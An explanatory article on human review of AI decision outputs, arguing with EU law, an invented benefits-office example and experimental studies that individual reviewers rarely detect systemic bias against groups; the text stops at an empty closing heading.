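# Human review of AI outputs: the limits of a single reviewer in catching systemic bias

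## What human review is asked to do, and what systemic bias is

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system produces and changes it where necessary. Public offices, banks, hospitals and employers use AI systems to assess benefit claims, approve credit, suggest diagnoses and screen applicants. Lawmakers worried about mistakes or discrimination often require a human reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a survey by Ben Green that found over forty government policies with such a requirement. But a reviewer reads cases one at a time, and some of the harm AI systems can do affects a whole group and consists of a pattern across thousands of cases. Anyone who sets up or judges a review process needs to know whether a person working case by case can catch that kind of harm.

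An AI system takes in a file and produces an output, such as a score, a warning flag or a recommended decision. A reviewer looks at the output, usually alongside the file, and either lets it stand or overrides it by rejecting or changing it. The organisation acts only after this review, so the decision is formally the reviewer's.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that if operators accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from earlier research.

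### Three places to put a person

"Human oversight" can mean at least three arrangements, which differ in what the overseer sees. A company that screens job applicants with software could use any of them. If a recruiter has to confirm each rejection before the letter goes out, the recruiter is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an AI output, or may change it, before it takes effect. If the letters go out automatically while a recruiter watches and can pull a case or halt the software, the recruiter is usually called a human on the loop. If nobody reviews individual rejections but an analyst compares the rejection rates of men and women each quarter, the company is using aggregate monitoring, which means comparing outputs, overrides and outcomes between groups over many cases.

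Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone "involved in a single, particular decision", which includes some people whom others would describe as on the loop. They also deliberately include people who only rubber-stamp decisions, because the law often puts people in that position.

The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, since an operator can still stop an output before it harms anyone. That reasoning is good when the harm is visible in the output itself, but weaker when the harm lies in how a system treats one group compared with another, because the recruiter who confirms letters sees one applicant at a time and only the analyst sees the rates. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related argument that UK and EU rules concentrate on certain set-ups that may not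 achieve what lawmakers want, and that the people in those set-ups risk becoming scapegoats for failures outside their control.

### What the reviewer is there for

Policymakers who require a reviewer rarely spell out the job. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may hold several of them at once:

- corrective: improving the decisions
- resilience: taking over, or stopping the system, when it malfunctions
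- justificatory: giving reasons for a decision
- dignitary: making sure that people do not have their lives settled by a machine alone
- accountability: carrying the legal or moral responsibility
- stand-in: showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation
- friction: slowing the process down
- "warm body": preserving a human job
- interface: linking the system to its users

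Several of these have little to do with getting decisions right. For example, a reviewer who is really there to take the blame can do that job perfectly without ever changing an output.

Catching bias belongs to the corrective role, which the three authors divide into error, situational and bias correction. Error correction means noticing that an output is factually wrong. Situational correction means adjusting an output that would suit most people but does not suit this one, as when a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and a treatment-risk calculator assumes that blood transfusions are available. Bias correction concerns outputs that may be statistically accurate, given the data behind them, but still reflect a systemic bias that conflicts with social values. A reviewer can often make the first two kinds of correction with the file and some knowledge of the world, but bias correction requires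 a comparison with how the system treats other people, which the file does not contain.

Michigan's unemployment agency provides an example of human review used to correct ordinary errors. Without human involvement, its MIDAS system accused claimants of fraud and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer a questionnaire. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers added, but 44% is still a very high error rate for reviewed cases. Neither figure shows whether the false accusations fell more heavily on some groups of claimants than on others. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

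Such commitments rest on an assumption that Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap, after "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers expect that combining people and machines will give them both a machine's consistency and a person's feel for context, and they overlook the new problems that the combination creates. This division of labour looks doubtful for systemic bias, because a feel for context helps with a single case, while finding systemic bias requires comparing many cases.

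Reviewers may also share the assumptions built into the system. Isabella Banks and Jacqueline Kernahan, two Dutch doctoral researchers, ran a workshop on two real decision-support systems, one from health care and one from welfare. According to AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), participants observed that both systems were based on the biased intuitions of the people who were supposed to check them. A workshop discussion is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake has little reason to notice it.

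### What EU law requires

Two EU laws account for much of the current interest in human review. The older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even then, the organisation needs safeguards, which may include a right to obtain human intervention (Irish Data Protection Commission, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*).

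Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can take its decisions outside the article by having a person review each one, provided the review is more than token. The article therefore encourages in-the-loop review in particular. It protects a person against a single decision and does not require organisations to compare decisions between groups.

Article 22 may yet change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package includes proposed amendments to the GDPR, one of which the digital-rights network EDRi considered a weakening of Article 22. An early draft from the Council, where the member states sit, dropped that amendment, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states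 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing wording stands until those negotiations conclude.

The EU AI Act takes another route and places duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas in which such systems operate. Article 14 of the Act deals with oversight, and the consolidated text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must supply them in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

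- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other uses, Article 14 sets no minimum number of reviewers.

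Whether all this covers bias against groups is open to interpretation. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that it does, because non-discrimination is one of the fundamental rights that oversight exists to protect. They also conclude that the Act only partly supports this aim and that, among other gaps, it lacks provisions on oversight at the level of the organisation. The Act's wording supports that conclusion, since the power to override applies to a "particular situation" and the only bias Article 14 names is automation bias. An overseer monitoring for anomalies could notice that one group fares worse, but only if someone supplies figures by group.

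Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the law firm CMS, it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include a benefits tool. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it after delays to the technical standards and the national enforcement bodies. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that form part of products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Article 14 in section 2.

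### What makes a bias systemic

Systemic bias is a repeated, unjustified disadvantage to a group across many outputs. It can exist even when each output looks defensible. This definition excludes three things that resemble systemic bias.

An isolated error occurs when, for example, a scanner misreads the income on one applicant's payslip and the model flags the file. The applicant may suffer badly, but the problem ends once someone corrects the figure. If the scanner regularly misreads documents in one script, the bias is systemic, and it affects the people who use that script year after year.

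Random inconsistency also differs from systemic bias. A model may flag one file and pass another that is almost identical because of a trivial detail. This violates what Corrêa and colleagues call individual fairness, under which people with the same attributes receive similar predictions. Group fairness, by contrast, requires that demographic groups receive outcomes at similar rates. An erratic system can be unfair to individuals without putting any group at a disadvantage if its errors are spread evenly across groups.

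Systemic bias is hardest to distinguish from a group difference that has a justification. An office that flags files with missing documents will flag more large households if large households more often leave documents out, and the office may have a good reason to want the documents. Whether the reason is good enough depends partly on values, and Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about which biases are a problem. It also depends on evidence, and the records can be misleading. If investigators have spent years looking harder at one neighbourhood, the files will show more irregularities there, and a model trained on those files will keep sending investigators there.

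A recital to the European Union's 2026 amending regulation gives an example of this kind of harm, in which biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools for permits and licences can effectively shut certain groups out of public services. The regulation therefore allows organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that build them, to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

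### The benefits office

An invented example illustrates these distinctions with numbers. Each year, a city benefits office receives 10,000 applications from people in group A and 10,000 from people in group B. In each group, 500 applications are irregular, meaning that the applicant is not entitled to the money, and the rest are sound. A model reads every application and flags all the irregular ones, which no real model would do, but it also flags some sound ones by mistake.

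| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Irregular files, all flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Sound files flagged by mistake | 500 | 1,000 |
| All flagged files | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Flag rate | 10% | 15% |
| Share of sound files flagged | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 67% |

The flag rates of 10% and 15% do not prove bias by themselves. If group B had 1,000 irregular files and the model wrongly flagged 500 sound files in each group, the flag rates would still be 10% and 15%, but an honest applicant's risk of being flagged would be nearly the same in both groups, 5.3% in A and 5.6% in B. In the office as described, irregular files are equally common in both groups, and an honest applicant from B is twice as likely to be flagged as one from A. This is systemic bias because the difference recurs every year and nothing in the example justifies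 it.

A reviewer reads each flagged file before the office acts on the flag. If the reviewer upholds the flag, the office refuses the application. If the reviewer overrides it, the office pays. The office pays applications without a flag without any review. The 2,500 flagged files go to 25 reviewers, 100 files each. Of those flags, 1,500 are wrong. The reviewers' catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they correct, so it would be 50% if they overrode 750 of the wrong flags.

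The office has 25 reviewers, but it still uses the single-reviewer model, in which one person checks each output alone and nobody is responsible for checking the pattern across outputs. No one at the office adds up the results by group. If the office assigns files at random, each reviewer's 100 files will include, on average, 40 from group A, of which 20 are sound, and 60 from group B, of which 40 are sound.

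## Working out whether the bias shows in a single case

Between them, the 25 reviewers in the benefits office read all 1,500 wrong flags. Whether any of them could notice that group B gets twice as many as group A depends on where the evidence is. A simple test for any harm an AI system might do is whether a reviewer with good judgement and all day to study one file could tell that something was wrong. If so, case-by-case review can catch the harm, though a hurried or trusting reviewer may still miss it. If not, a more careful reviewer will not help, because the evidence is in other files or in no file at all.

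### Three places to look for the evidence

Some harms are visible in a single file. If the model reads a monthly wage as a weekly one and flags the applicant for earning too much, the reviewer can see the mistake by opening the payslip. A slur in an AI-drafted letter is even easier to catch, because the reviewer needs only the letter. Such harms may fall on one group more than another, but a reviewer can fix each one without knowing that.

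Other harms are visible only across many cases. An honest applicant from group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest applicant from group A, but a reviewer cannot see this in a single file because it is a difference between two rates. The reviewer may well spot that a particular flag is wrong. If reviewers corrected every wrong flag, they would remove the inequality without noticing it. But if they missed the same share of wrong flags in both groups, an honest applicant from group B would still be twice as likely to remain flagged.

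US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) cites journalists' finding that COMPAS misclassified Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. A judge looking at one defendant's score could have doubted it, but could not have seen this disparity from that score alone.

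Finally, some of the evidence lies outside the reviewers' caseload. The model passed 9,000 sound applications from group A and 8,500 from group B, and the office paid them without review. Nobody can work out an honest applicant's risk of being flagged without counting those files. If the model had also been more lenient with irregular applications from one group, the office would have paid those without review too, and no reviewer would have seen them. The office also has no file on people who never applied, perhaps because they had seen a neighbour denied a valid claim. To find out how many there are, it would have to compare its applications with population figures or ask people outside the office.

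### What one reviewer could count

In the example of unequal flag rates, suppose one reviewer records which group each flagged file comes from. After a year, the reviewer has read 100 flagged files. The two groups apply in equal numbers, so about 50 of those files would come from group B if the model flagged both groups at the same rate, but about 60 do.

The ten extra files could be due to chance, because the count would vary even with an even-handed model. The standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 files for 100 files that each have a 50% chance of coming from group B. A count of 60 is therefore 2 standard deviations above the expected 50. Many people reject chance as the explanation at 2 standard deviations. That threshold is reasonable here, since an even-handed model would send a reviewer 60 or more files from group B only about 3% of the time.

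But 60 is an average, so one reviewer's hundred files might include 54 from group B and another's 67. Roughly half the reviewers will end the year below the threshold and miss the bias, even if they keep a perfect tally and apply a sensible rule to it.

| | One reviewer, one year | One reviewer, four years | All 25 reviewers, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged files | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Expected from group B if flag rates were equal | 50 | 200 | 1,250 |
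| Average number from group B | 60 | 240 | 1,500 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Pooling the files from the whole office makes the bias clear. Group B accounts for 1,500 flagged files, where 1,250 would be expected. With a standard deviation of 25 files, the gap of 250 is 10 standard deviations, too large to put down to luck. The gap grows in proportion to the number of files, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so 25 times as many files make the bias five times as clear.

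The office could get most of the evidence it needs by asking its 25 reviewers for their tallies. About half would report 60 or more, whereas with an even-handed model probably only one or none would. But under the single-reviewer system nobody is responsible for asking, and a reviewer with a tally of 62 doesn't know whether colleagues have seen the same thing.

### The missing denominator

All of this assumed that the reviewer knows half the applicants come from group B, which they couldn't learn from the flagged files. If group B made up 60% of applicants, we would expect about 60 of every 100 flagged files to come from group B even if the model were unbiased. A flag rate is the number of flags divided by the number of applications, and a reviewer who sees only flagged files doesn't know the number of applications.

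A reviewer might compare the share of wrong flags in each group, which needs no outside figure. Someone who judged every file correctly would find, on average, that 20 of the 40 flags from group A were wrong (50%) and 40 of the 60 from group B (67%). With so few files, that difference is only about 1.7 standard deviations, which is weaker evidence than the simple tally. The comparison also depends on the reviewer having judged every file correctly, which is in doubt.

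*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of the same problem, in which someone sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but does not know how that civil servant treats everyone else. The observer may be right to suspect discrimination, but can only guess without that comparison.

### How the layout of the figures changes what people see

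The arithmetic gives the limit for a reviewer who counts. Most people do not count, and psychologists have been testing since the 1980s how well they do without counting. None of the experiments below involved reviewers of AI outputs, and most used students or online volunteers and invented organisations. They are still relevant to the benefits office because they varied how much of the data a person sees at once, which is what separates a reviewer from an analyst.

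In 1986, Faye Crosby and colleagues published early work on whether bias shows in a single case. Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes the design of several such studies. Students read about a made-up company in which all ten departments discriminated by sex. Half of them saw the sex, performance and salary figures in one large table, and the other half saw them one department at a time. The students with the large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

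Cordova (1992), in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*, examined whether students who read the pay figures department by department noticed that women earned less. Opotow (1992), in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, reports that people could recognise the pay gap in either format, but only those who had the aggregate figures attributed it to sex discrimination. A reviewer could likewise notice that many of the flagged files come from group B without suspecting bias. Each case, viewed alone, nearly always has some local explanation, such as a missing document or an odd date.

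A more recent experiment supports the distinction between seeing a disadvantage and calling it discrimination. *Attention as a Bottleneck in Moral Judgment* reports on 1,159 people in the United States who judged hiring decisions while a webcam tracked their eyes. Some failures occurred because people did not look long enough to detect the discrimination, and others because people detected it and then discounted it. Telling reviewers to look harder would address only the first kind of failure.

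Detection also depends on the kind of inequity in the figures. Rutte and colleagues (1994), in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, again used a company with ten departments and gave people the qualifications and salaries of its women and men. People easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less. They had more difficulty when the better-qualified sex still earned more in each department despite the discrimination. Suppose the women in a department have ten years' experience and the men five. If the women earn less, the problem is easy to see. If they earn slightly more, a reader has to work out how much the extra five years should be worth.

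Unequal flag rates are one of the harder kinds of bias to see in a single case. The office flags some sound files from both groups, but at a higher rate for group B. It never visibly pays a weak applicant from group A while refusing a stronger one from group B. A reviewer would have to compare the two flag rates, and reading individual files gives them no reason to do so.

People affected by a bias are not much better placed than reviewers to notice it. Gilbert also describes a 1980s study led by Crosby, in which 163 women earned significantly less on average than 182 men of comparable age, education, training and occupational level. Most of the women agreed that sex discrimination was a serious social problem, but only 13 felt that they and women in general were shortchanged. Gilbert reports emotional reasons for this as well as the format of the information, so the figure does not isolate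 the effect of seeing a single case. The finding is still a reason not to rely on complaints to catch what reviewers miss.

### Seeing only the refusals

A reviewer of flagged files sees only one side of the model's decisions. In *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (2022), Christopher Hsee and Xilin Li tested how this affects people's judgement in ten experiments. In the first, they told 448 Americans about a school principal who had hired half of the applicants for teaching jobs. The applicants were 20% women and 80% men, all equally qualified. Some participants learned that 20% of those hired were women, and the rest learned that 20% of those rejected were women. Each fact implies the other, and either one means that the principal hired women and men at the same rate.

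Participants who saw the hires judged that the principal discriminated against women, while those who saw the rejections judged that the principal discriminated against men. On a scale where 5 meant no discrimination and higher numbers meant discrimination against women, the first group's average was 5.64 and the second's was 4.53.

Hsee and Li's explanation is that people neglect the side they have not been shown, even when they could easily infer it, and expect the side they have been shown to be split about evenly. A separate sample, asked for the ideal share of women among those hired or rejected, gave answers close to 50%, although only a fifth of the applicants were women. Carelessness does not seem to be the cause. In another experiment, the researchers paid people for accurate judgements and tested their understanding, and the effect remained among the roughly 96% who passed the checks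 and could work out the missing side.

These judgements also affected what people did. In an experiment about a research assistant who graded essays, 36 of the writers supported Biden and 12 supported Trump, and the assistant passed half of each group. Among participants who supported Biden, 11% of those who saw the breakdown of the passes wanted a different assistant, compared with 51% of those who saw the breakdown of the fails.

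The benefits office avoids this problem only because its two groups are the same size. Hsee and Li found no framing effect when the groups in the candidate pool were equal. Suppose instead that group B made up 20% of the 20,000 applicants and the flag rates stayed at 10% for group A and 15% for group B. The model would flag 1,600 files from group A and 600 from group B, so about 27% of the flagged files would come from group B. A reviewer who vaguely expected an even split would conclude that the model favoured group B, when it was actually flagging group B at 1.5 times the rate of group A. Unequal group sizes are the normal situation, since minorities are by definition smaller groups.

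A simple remedy worked in the laboratory. Hsee and Li gave 604 people a case about a college that had admitted half of its applicants. A general request to think about the information left the usual gap in place, with averages of 5.55 and 4.72. When people were instead asked to calculate how many applicants from each part of the city were in the half they had not seen, the averages were 4.97 and 4.95. The prompt added no information, but people could do the calculation because they knew how many had applied from each group. The office's reviewers do not know this, so the office would have to tell them first.

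Even when reviewers are given figures, someone has to choose which ones to show them. Law and colleagues asked 16 participants to audit invented models for rating employees, using two screens. One listed only the measures on which software had detected a statistically significant difference between groups. The other showed every measure and highlighted the significant ones. Participants often wanted to look into measures the software had not flagged, but they tended to give those measures less thought when they had the short list. The study was small and preliminary, but the office could reasonably conclude that whoever reads its figures should see all of them.

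Layout can influence decisions too. *The isolated choice effect* reports an experiment in which people who made hiring decisions one after another chose Black men less often than people who made several hiring decisions together. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a systematic review, counted ten studies that changed what decision-makers saw or how they saw it, seven of which succeeded. Because these studies concern people choosing candidates rather than checking a machine, they only hint at how layout might affect reviewers.

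### Ability and threshold

A reviewer who misses discrimination may be unable to tell a discriminatory decision from a fair one, or may be able to tell but want more evidence before saying so. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Psychologists developed it for questions such as whether a listener had heard a faint tone.

Each case gives the observer an impression of how strong the evidence of discrimination is. Discriminatory cases give a stronger impression on average, but fair cases sometimes look bad and discriminatory ones sometimes look fine, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the observer starts to say "discrimination". (Jakob and colleagues call a person's placing of the threshold "response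 bias". "Threshold" avoids one more sense of the word "bias".)

Jakob and colleagues applied the theory in five online studies, which they describe as the first to measure the two quantities separately for judgements of discrimination. Participants first learned a company's rule for pay rises from examples. An employee deserved a rise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Once participants could correctly predict 18 of 20 consecutive decisions, they heard of complaints about biased decisions. They then reviewed 256 decisions, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and marked the ones that might be biased. In the first study, the company's panel had denied rises to half of the women who deserved one and granted rises to half of the men who did not.

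The 247 participants in that study had an average sensitivity of 1.66 and a threshold 0.15 above the neutral point. A typical participant would therefore mark about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. If a training course made people more suspicious and lowered the threshold by half a standard deviation, they would mark 88% of the unjust decisions but also 32% of the just ones. If it instead raised sensitivity by one standard deviation, they would mark the same 88% of the unjust decisions and only 7% of the just ones. Anyone buying awareness training for reviewers ought to know whether it raises sensitivity or lowers the threshold.

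The five studies suggest that the shift will usually be in the threshold for suspecting bias. Participants were readier to suspect bias when the panel had denied a pay rise than when it had granted one, whether or not the decision was unjust. They were also readier to suspect it when a woman had lost out or a man had gained, which fits what most people expect of sex discrimination at work. Both effects came mainly or entirely from changes in the threshold. Sensitivity hardly moved, and Jakob and colleagues conclude that it is probably harder to change. They leave open whether accountability, professional training or rewards for accuracy would make a difference, since their volunteers had none of these.

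Reviewers at the benefits office see only proposed refusals, the kind of decision in which people most readily suspect unfairness. If a model favoured a group by approving its members' irregular applications, reviewers wouldn't see those files, and they would be slower to suspect bias even if they did.

### Does an experienced reviewer sense the pattern?

Managers who rely on review sometimes object that someone who has read files for years develops a feel for when the system is treating a group badly, whether or not they keep a tally. The objection is fair, and the evidence partly supports it.

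A longer tally makes the bias easier to detect. After four years, a reviewer would have about 240 files from group B where 200 would be expected. That difference is 4 standard deviations, and the tally would exceed the threshold of 2 standard deviations about 98% of the time. But over those four years the model would have wrongly flagged 4,000 sound applications from group B.

People can also pick up a pattern without counting. In their second study, Jakob and colleagues reversed the panel's bias for some participants, so that it favoured women. Participants then rated the panel on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant no bias and higher numbers meant bias in favour of men. The average rating was 3.01 among those who had seen men favoured and 1.62 among those who had seen women favoured. Both groups therefore got the direction right after 256 cases, which would be two and a half years of files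 at the benefits office. But participants rated the unexpected bias, in favour of women, as weaker, and a third group who saw decisions with no sex bias still gave an average of 2.24. The ratings reflected both the decisions people saw and what they already believed about companies.

The fourth study is the most informative for reviewers of AI systems. The panel assigned employees to one of two equally good departments, and its mistakes were as lopsided as before. Every woman it misplaced went to one department, and every man it misplaced went to the other. No stereotype would lead anyone to expect this pattern. Participants were good at spotting individual mistakes (sensitivity was 2.18, higher than in the pay studies) but barely noticed the pattern. Asked how often each kind of mistake had occurred, from 0 (never) to 6 (always), they gave about 2.9 both to the kinds that had occurred and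 to the kinds that never had. In the pay version, the equivalent ratings were about 3.6 and 2.3. The only sign of learning in the department version was a faint statistical trace.

These participants had several advantages over a benefits reviewer. They knew the correct rule, they had heard that there were complaints, they saw placements in both departments rather than only one side of the panel's decisions, and they got through the cases in under an hour. They could correct errors one by one and still not see which group the errors affected, so a reviewer who reads two files a week has little chance of seeing it. The biases people do sense will tend to be familiar ones, and an AI system can easily produce unfamiliar ones. It might, for instance, wrongly flag people who have recently changed their surname or whose landlords write receipts by hand.

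Experience can also mislead a reviewer. Over the years, a reviewer with strong automation bias who upholds nearly every flag will refuse about three applicants from group B for every two from group A, and will remember nearly all of them as irregular. The reviewer will come away with a sense that people from group B cheat more, which is false in this office.

An experienced reviewer's unease about a group's files is a good reason to count the model's decisions, and the count has to include the applications that the model passed. But if 25 experienced reviewers have noticed nothing, the office has learned very little about whether its model is biased.

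## Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches

Every wrong flag in the benefits office reaches a reviewer, so the number of honest applicants who lose a payment depends on what share of those flags the reviewers catch.

A reviewer's catch rate is easy to overestimate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-assisted checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of genuine flagged errors, and also tries 60% and 100%. Those reviewers have a fairly easy job, because the flag shows them where to look. Reviewers who have to find the machine's own mistakes often do worse. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases, so they caught 52% to 67% of the errors. In a more recent study by Biro and colleagues, cited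 in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Why people miss errors they could see

Psychologists divide the mistakes that come from automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A benefits reviewer makes an error of commission by upholding a flag for excess income although the payslip in the file shows a lower wage. The reviewer makes an error of omission if the model's summary leaves out a landlord's letter and the reviewer never opens it.

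A score can also distort the judgement of someone who does read the file. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. A reviewer who sees a risk score of 85 out of 100 starts out suspicious and may stop adjusting too early. Confirmation bias then affects how the reviewer reads everything else. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe this bias in *Confirmation bias* as favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs. An odd date on a form looks like evidence of fraud after a high score but like a mistake after a low one.

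When errors are rare, a reviewer can sensibly choose not to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does the arithmetic for a reviewer of short financial briefs. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, and a missed error loses 10 hours, or 600 minutes, so full checking saves time only if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of the briefs contain an error. The reviewer in that test was an AI model, but the same calculation applies to anyone with limited time. In the benefits office, 60% of the flags are wrong, so the reviewers have good reason to check. Reviewers at a bank whose model errs in 1% of cases have much less reason. This is a problem if the errors cluster, because a model with a 1% error rate overall can be wrong 15% of the time about a group that makes up 5% of the files. The calculation also leaves out harm to the applicant if the organisation counts only its own losses.

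Finally, people who stop doing a task themselves may get worse at it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) warn that long reliance on accurate AI may erode doctors' diagnostic skills, and cite an observational study of this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies. All the experiments below are too short to measure any such loss of skill.

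### Harsh errors and lenient errors

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested whether it matters that a mistake comes from a machine. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI grader. They also varied the student's work, so that the 5 was either too harsh, for an exercise with four right answers and a fair grade of 8, or too lenient, for one with a single right answer and a fair grade of 2.

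The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. When the harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, the average distance was about 1.4 points. Labeling it as an AI's added 0.3 points, or 22%. For the lenient grade, the average distance was about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So teachers corrected less of the lenient error than of the harsh one, regardless of who had made it. The AI label made a difference only when the student deserved a higher grade. Every wrong flag in the benefits office is a harsh error, because it would cost an honest applicant money. Volunteers in the experiments by Jakob and colleagues were most likely to suspect unfairness when somebody had lost out, but they were judging a human panel. People may be slower to suspect that a machine's decision is unfairly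 harsh.

Megalokonomou's explanation, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness as competence. The paper's statistical analysis tentatively supports this. Teachers rated the grader after seeing the proposed grade and giving their own. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the proposed grade was harsh, although the difference was smaller than when it was lenient.

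The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect on older teachers, science teachers or those who felt less confident with technology. Some of these comparisons are too imprecise to show that the groups differ. Still, an office that picks its keenest technology users as reviewers should not assume they will be the most critical.

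### A system that gets worse

An AI system can also work well for months and then fail. Schlicker and colleagues simulated this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and none in the last. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before judging. The others recorded their own judgement first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation.

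The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Even 81% was a poor result, because accepting every recommendation in the first block would have scored 90%. The participants had overridden more right recommendations than wrong ones. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so their 58% accuracy was also their catch rate, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

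Lack of skill does not explain the decline. Among participants who judged first, accuracy before seeing the recommendation did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but some gave up a correct answer after seeing it. Their confidence in their own judgement also dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

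Only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes. This was a small laboratory study with an unusually abrupt failure. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Participants overrode more than half of the wrong recommendations in that block, but most of them did not notice that the system had broken down.

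### Which errors people catch

A single catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers planted the errors themselves and showed each participant ten tables, each with a proposed value.

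| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented value, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

People missed most of the rule errors even though the instructions were at the bottom of every screen. A benefits reviewer would probably spot a misread wage easily but have much more trouble noticing that the model had misapplied a rule about shared custody. If such a rule mostly concerns one group, that group will suffer from the errors reviewers are worst at catching.

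Beck and colleagues also required some participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants were no less accurate overall (68%, against 66% for the others), and they rejected fewer correct values, but they missed more of the AI's errors. An office that demands a written justification for each override but none for agreement should expect a similar effect. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the outputs and another correct them.

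Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Sceptics of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, and the researchers had attitude scores for fewer than half of the participants, but it fits the result for the technologically confident teachers in Greece.

Timing participants would not have identified the careless ones. People spent about as long on wrong values as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. But a regression that controlled for other factors found that slower participants caught more errors and also rejected more correct values.

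### Reviewers who were not swayed

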